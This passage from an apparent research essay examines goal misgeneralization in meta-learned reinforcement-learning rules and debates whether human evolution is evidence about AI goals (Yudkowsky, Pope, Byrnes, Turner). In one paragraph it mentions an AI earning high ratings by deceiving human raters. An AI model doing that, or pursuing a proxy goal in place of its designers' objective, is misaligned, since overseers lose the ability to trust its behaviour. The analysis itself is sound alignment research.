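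This calculation supplies a candidate for the alternative reward, but it doesn't prove that the agent pursues it. An experiment in the later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues gives reason for caution. In PPO, a part of the agent called the critic estimates the return from each state, and the policy learns from these estimates. To check what the CoinRun critic valued, Koch and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without the coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

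They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic alone would have given the wrong answer, even though the critic helped to train the policy. A learned loss is likewise only one influence on an agent's behaviour.

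### The earlier cases

The table applies the three checks to failures from the previous sections.

| Case | True return | Score on another reward | With more training | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free loss after the reward reverses (derived) | Far below that of a robot that falls over at once | High on the old reward | Gets worse | Goal divergence |
| DQNReg agent in the room that pays for staying (calculated) | 0, where staying earns 3 | Best possible on the reward minus 0.05 per step | No change | Goal divergence |
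| RL² ant with its target on the left | Negative, where standing still earns 0 | Positive on "walk right", but lower than before | Not reported | Probably goal divergence |
| MAML ant with its target on the left | Negative after one update | High on "walk right" after one update | Improves slowly | A habit that fades |
| EPG cheetah in the test by Kirsch and colleagues | −571 | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear |
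| EPG hopper after update 128 | Declines, then crashes | Not reported | Collapses | Competence failure |
| LPG on Yars' Revenge | Mediocre | Not reported | Settles early | Probably competence failure |
| VeLO on Atari and very large models | Low, or training fails | Not reported | Stalls or fails | Competence failure |

The two cases that pass every check can be worked out on paper. In both, the rule pushes agents towards a reward that differs from the current one and is easy to state.

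For the ant in RL², walking right might be a goal, in the loose sense that it predicts what the ant does, or it might only be a gait that the ant can't steer. The design of GoalAnt favours the first reading. Its tasks vary the ant's starting rotation, so an ant that only walked forward would have set off in a different direction each time. To reach targets on the right, it had to steer. If the reversed-target test also varied the rotation, the ant was still steering right after doing so had begun to reduce its reward.

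The ant's body is much the same on all sides, so it could probably also have gone left, which would meet Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization. The main evidence for lost competence is its lower speed. Researchers could test this by putting a barrier in the ant's way. If it walked round the barrier and carried on to the right, it would be hard to describe as merely stuck in a habit.

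The cheetah's return of −571 doesn't by itself show whether the learned loss trained it to run backwards or left it thrashing on the spot. In the usual version of this simulation, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cheetah loses up to 0.6 per step for driving its six joints at full power, so thrashing alone could bring the return close to −600. Its average forward speed would distinguish the two cases, but the published returns don't include it.

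For LPG on Yars' Revenge, the best guess is that agents stalled, but Oh and colleagues' learning curves don't rule out the other explanation. Someone could check by training agents directly on a few alternative goals, such as staying alive as long as possible, and comparing them with LPG's agents.

Competence failures may be so common here because goal divergence requires competence. Koch and colleagues list three conditions for it: training diverse enough to give the agent skills that work in other environments, a proxy that tracks the true reward in training, and a new environment where the two differ. A learned rule that can't train a capable agent on the new task fails to meet the first condition, whatever proxies it contains. If so, goal divergence is more likely to be found in rules like DiscoRL's, which train capable agents in many environments, than in the early rules.

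### Whether the agent could have known

One objection is that the agent had no way to know which feature mattered. In the maze, the yellow color and the gem shape always appeared together, and nobody told the agent that its designers cared about shape, so it seems harsh to call the result a failure. Koch and colleagues grant that expecting the agent to pick out the coin may seem unreasonable, but they answer that this ambiguity makes the problem difficult, because proxies are common in complex environments.

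The reply is correct about the maze agent and about reward-free losses, since neither receives any information that would resolve the question. That lack of information is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it doesn't change the consequences. In the two-option example, an agent that doesn't know could stay undecided and average 0.5, but the agent with the 0.2 and 0.8 weights acts as though it knew and ends up with almost nothing.

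The reply doesn't work for RL². The rewards its ant received showed that it no longer gained by walking right, though the outer loop had never selected it to act on them. The same would be true of a learned reward that kept steering agents away from B when B now gave a reward of 1.

Designers can often tell a changed goal from lost competence with little effort. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the test levels. For a learned rule, designers can similarly add meta-training tasks in which suspected proxies differ from the true objective. In the two-option example, adding one task that offers (1, 0) against (0, 1) makes the outer loop favour weights that put more on the true feature than on the other.

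This rules out some possibilities but leaves others open. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would pass, and an agent trained with them would still prefer an option with features (0, 2), which it values at 0.98, over one with features (1, 0), which it values at 0.51. A task offering those two options would rule these weights out, but the designers would have to think of including it.

An agent may also learn from a new environment without being given rewards there. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it keep learning on the test levels without reward information. It reports that this agent generalised to the coin. An agent can learn from unrewarded experience that the coin is no longer always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the designers wanted, so something else in the method must have led it to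 favour the coin.

A reward-free loss could use a similar warning. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ first differ in its inputs, the system could stop and ask someone to measure the true reward. In the two-option example, one measurement would be enough, because a reward of 0 for option B shows that the reward never depended on feature 2.

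## What the results say about the comparison with natural selection

People who worry that training can leave an AI with goals of its own often cite human evolution. Evolution, like meta-learning, has two nested loops, so the experiments with learned rules are more directly relevant to the comparison than most machine-learning results are.

### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection spreads the genes that leave the most copies of themselves. Biologists measure this with inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies in a person's relatives as well as in their children. People descend from a long line of organisms that did well by this measure, yet few people pursue fitness itself. They want good food, sex and friends, and when contraception let them have sex without having children, many used it.

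*AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect AI much smarter than people to be lethal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its author and a co-founder of MIRI, argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't create an AI that represents that loss internally and keeps pursuing it in changed conditions. His example is humans, the only case he knows of in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence, and he thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again.

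He also explains why skills should survive a change of conditions better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case and differs elsewhere causes no error during training, so nothing corrects it. On his account, the break with fitness also came late. Farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of human abilities and didn't cause the break immediately. Contraception and other technology then arrived in one fast burst.

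One example is enough to show that training on an objective need not produce an agent that pursues it, and CoinRun provides another. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that we should expect the agent's goals to diverge from the training objective.

Not everyone accepts that the human case is a failure. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, remarks that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. He then gives a reply he credits to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe.

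He also imagines a designer, Ev, who built humans for fitness 100,000 years ago and has only now come back to look at them. He asks whether she would be pleased or horrified if medicine replaced DNA with a better molecule. Either reaction fits everything she did when she designed them, so he thinks the question is silly. Researchers who evolve a loss mostly avoid this difficulty because they write down the outer objective and can compute it on a new task.

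### Which part corresponds to which

Yudkowsky compares natural selection to the training of an AI, and a person to the trained AI. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code an engineer writes to train a Pac-Man player. In his version, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and an adult to the trained player. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings in the code.

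A learned loss fits this second pairing almost literally. The outer loop corresponds to natural selection, the loss to inherited reward circuitry, and the inner-loop agent to a person who learns within a lifetime. Reward circuitry is the parts of the brain that respond to things like sweetness and pain and strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to them.

| | Natural selection | Learned loss | RL² | PPO alone |
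|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer score | Copies of genes in later generations | The trained agent's return | Return over several episodes | None, since there is no outer loop |
| What a new learner inherits | The genome, including reward circuitry | The loss | All the policy's weights | The loss that people wrote |
| What changes within a lifetime | The brain | The new agent's weights | The hidden state | The policy's weights |

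RL² is closer to Yudkowsky's pairing because its outer loop shapes behaviour directly and produces a learner. The reversed-target test therefore covered both pairings on the same robot.

A learned loss is only a partial match for the genome, which also builds the body and supplies some ready-made behaviour. The variant of Evolved Policy Gradients that evolved starting weights along with the loss therefore resembles the genome more than the plain version does. The outer objectives differ too. Fitness is relative, and Byrnes notes that its average across a species is fixed by definition, whereas every robot in a family could earn a higher return at the same time.

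### From reward circuitry to values

Turner thinks that people rely too heavily on how evolution produced human values as evidence about AI. He considers the way a person's reward circuitry produces their values much more informative. That process works through many small local updates, using reinforcement learning and prediction, as AI training does. It has also happened billions of times in slightly different conditions. Turner grants that the differences between brains and artificial networks weaken this evidence, but he argues that evolution is even less like AI training in nearly all of those respects.

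Turner's distinction matches the two gaps between an outer objective and an agent. The step from natural selection to reward circuitry corresponds to the gap between the outer objective and what the rule rewards, and the step from circuitry to values corresponds to the gap between what the rule rewards and what the agent pursues. An AI trained with a hand-written reward has no evolved rule, so he is right that the second step is the better guide to it. Experiments with learned losses mostly concern the first step.

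The second step isn't reassuring either, and Turner doesn't claim that it is. He describes human values themselves as a failure to match the human reward system. Byrnes makes a similar point when he says he doesn't want cocaine, even though it would trigger his reward circuitry. In machine learning, the evidence comes from agents that still ran past the coin or headed for the yellow star, even though PPO had trained them with a correct reward.

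Turner also objects to the idea that alignment has a separate tendency not to generalise. Suppose an AI seems to care about bananas but turns out to care about fruit in general. Yudkowsky would say that its alignment failed to generalise. Turner would say that the AI never had the intended value and that training should have shaped it differently. Both descriptions also fit the maze agent that went for the yellow star. The choice between them matters more for the remedy, because Turner's description suggests looking at what training strengthened early on.

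### Pope's three conditions

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the most detailed case against the comparison. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities during which the methods that kept it on its designers' goals stop working. Pope argues that the human jump in abilities had causes that AI development lacks, and that reproducing them would be reckless. A developer would have to deliberately build an inner optimiser whose loss doesn't include the developer's aims, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer optimiser, and let it run unsupervised.

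The billions come from a rough calculation. A brain that makes two updates a second for a 20-year generation makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise of human abilities. He also thinks AI developers already avoid the waste that made this rise possible, because they put their computation into one large training run.

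He explains the divergence in goals separately. Reward circuitry contains no term for fitness, and evolution doesn't correct people who learn the wrong thing. In the discussion under his post, he adds that no organism could have learned from fitness directly, because it can only be estimated from descendants, who arrive long after the behaviour that produced them. The result was what engineers call reward shaping, in which earlier events such as sex are rewarded.

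He then describes almost exactly what the experiments on learned losses study. An outer search adjusts a reward function $F$ so that agents trained on $F$ score well on another criterion $C$. He says that if $F$ rewards only things that correlated with $C$, new agents trained on the same $F$ in a fresh environment will no longer do well on $C$. He likewise sees a person today as a new training run with old reward circuitry and new data, rather than an ancestral human moved to a new place.

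The reward-free loss for the hopper meets two of his three conditions. Its designers built the inner learner deliberately and left reward out of its inputs, and no outer loop corrects it during a test. It falls far short of the third, a ratio of a billion, because each hopper made only 128 policy updates per outer step. If the reward were reversed, the same loss would still train hoppers to go the wrong way, because that result depends only on the loss's inputs. The ratio may matter for a sudden jump in abilities, but a goal can diverge from the outer objective without it.

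Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asks why the ratio must be in the billions when it would be enough for the inner optimiser to be better at the relevant tasks. He also doesn't see why it matters whether anyone created the inner optimiser deliberately.

Pope had further practical reasons to doubt that developers would build such systems. He pointed to a follow-up study of MAML that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. This agrees with the ant experiment, where the MAML ant's starting weights already produced most of its walking. DiscoRL has since made meta-learned rules look more useful than they did in 2023, but its rule receives the reward, so it doesn't meet Pope's first condition.

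### How much one example can prove

Mowshowitz also argues that Pope's title can't be right. If humans had developed slowly over millions of years and had consciously pursued genetic fitness, he says, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so observing the opposite must be bad news to some degree.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much. Let $H$ be the claim that training usually leaves agents pursuing something other than the training objective, and let $E$ be the observation that people don't pursue fitness:

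$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\lnot H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \cdot \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \lnot H)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with 50% confidence in $H$. They think the peculiarities of evolution would have produced $E$ with a probability of 90% even if $H$ were false, and 99% if it were true. Observing $E$ then raises their confidence in $H$ to about 52%. If people had turned out to pursue fitness, it would have dropped to about 9%. So Mowshowitz can be right that the human case is evidence, even if that evidence is very weak.

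Pope would not accept even that much. In a comment on Mowshowitz's response, he rejects both the use of the example as evidence for a sharp left turn in AI and attempts to salvage it as an analogy for other aspects of AI development. If he is right about the mechanism, the two probabilities in the last fraction should be equal, so $E$ is not evidence either way.

With a single historical case, this depends on how probable each side thinks $E$ was. Machine-learning experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can change one part of the system and rerun it.

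### Selecting policies directly

A commenter under Pope's post doubted that the two-level structure mattered so much, and would expect similar failures if evolution had selected behaviour directly, without reward circuitry. Many curves pass through the same set of points, and most of them go wrong away from those points. Likewise, a search over limited data will tend to find a solution that fails elsewhere, unless the learner happens to have a helpful built-in preference among solutions.

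Pope answered that selecting policies directly would amount to repeated random search, which roughly approximates gradient descent. He thinks the important difference is that genes mostly set up learning and reward, whereas a network's weights can specify behaviour directly, so results from evolution provide very little evidence about deep learning.

The ant results count against the simple claim that evolution produces proxies and gradient descent doesn't. Evolution strategies found the loss with which ants learned to reach targets on the left. Gradient-based training produced the RL² policy that kept walking right and the starting weights that led the MAML ant to do the same. The CoinRun agents acquired their proxy without any outer loop, so the commenter was right that directly trained policies can also end up with one.

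The ant results fit Pope's distinction between setting up learning and specifying behaviour, but that fit doesn't support his optimism. The ants that inherited only a loss adapted to the new side, while the ants that inherited behaviour didn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the ants with a learned loss also had no old habits to undo.

His point about supervision is stronger. Developers can inspect an agent at any time and train it further, and in CoinRun a small change to the training levels corrected much of the problem. Nothing similar happens to a person whose habits don't lead to children. Mowshowitz answers that fitness does supervise culture, since celibate religious communities stayed small, but that this control weakened as culture began to change faster.

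### Rules that receive the outer signal

A sweet tooth is much like a reward-free loss. The tongue detects sugar and the brain strengthens the behaviour that led to it, without any signal of how many grandchildren will follow. Contraception is an even closer match to the reversed hopper reward. It leaves most of the experience of sex unchanged, so the reward circuitry receives nearly the same inputs and trains the same behaviour, even though the effect on fitness is completely different.

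This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion for reward-free losses, but it doesn't help decide between him and Pope, who also expects an $F$ that rewards only correlates of $C$ to diverge from $C$. They disagree about whether AI training resembles that case.

Reward-reading rules are a better test of that disagreement, and they have no counterpart in human evolution. LPG came from a search on toy tasks but still trained Atari agents to collect points, because each new game supplied its own points. A human counterpart would need a sensor in each brain that measured how every action affected fitness and reinforced the action accordingly. Pope says that AI developers have this option and evolution didn't, and the results with LPG and DiscoRL support him. A reward-reading rule can still add a bias, as DQNReg does, but that is a far smaller departure than rewarding sugar instead of fitness.

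The same results qualify Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. When the ant's target moved, walking right earned a negative reward, and a loss that used the reward corrected the ant's direction as readily as training corrects a wrong prediction. This correction requires a signal and a learner that responds to it. The hopper's loss has no such signal, and the RL² ant received one but did not change direction.

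However, in all of these experiments the reward is the objective by definition. Yudkowsky doubts that people can supply such a reward for what they really want. Human raters make systematic errors, and an AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving them. A learned rule that faithfully followed their ratings would therefore train every agent on a proxy. Pope is more hopeful, partly because human values arose from reinforcement learning on shaped rewards, which suggests to him that training can produce them. Experiments on games with exact scores can't settle this disagreement.

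### Agents that understand the objective

The experiments leave out the most disturbing part of the human case. Byrnes quotes Nate Soares, who points out that the apes humans evolved from couldn't reason about genetic fitness, whereas people can. People understand the theory and could act on it, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons those apes did.

The RL² ant comes closest to this. Its reward is one more input to a network with frozen weights, much as a fact about fitness is to someone reading a biology book. Such information changes behaviour only if something in the learner already uses it. But the ant has no concept of a target or an outer objective, and its training probably never taught it what a negative reward implies. Ignorance of this kind can't explain why an adult who knows how children are made buys contraceptives.

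The experiments also don't reproduce how humans changed their own environment by inventing things like ice cream and video games, since it was the researchers who moved the ant's target. Byrnes argues that these inventions would surprise Ev most, because a learner that keeps acquiring new options will reach situations that nobody could have included in its training. He expects the designers of future AI to be surprised in the same way, though he grants that close supervision, which Ev never tried, would make a big difference.

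An experiment closer to the human case would need an agent that can read. Researchers could give it a written statement of the true score on every task and train it on a learned reward that doesn't use the statement. The learned reward and the true score would agree in meta-training but conflict on the test tasks. The researchers would first ask the agent which action earns the most under the written score, and check separately that it can carry that action out. If it answers correctly, has the skill, and still settles on what the learned reward favours, the experiment will have reproduced the pattern that Soares describes. If it answers incorrectly, its behaviour could be explained, like the ant's, by not knowing what the true score rewards.
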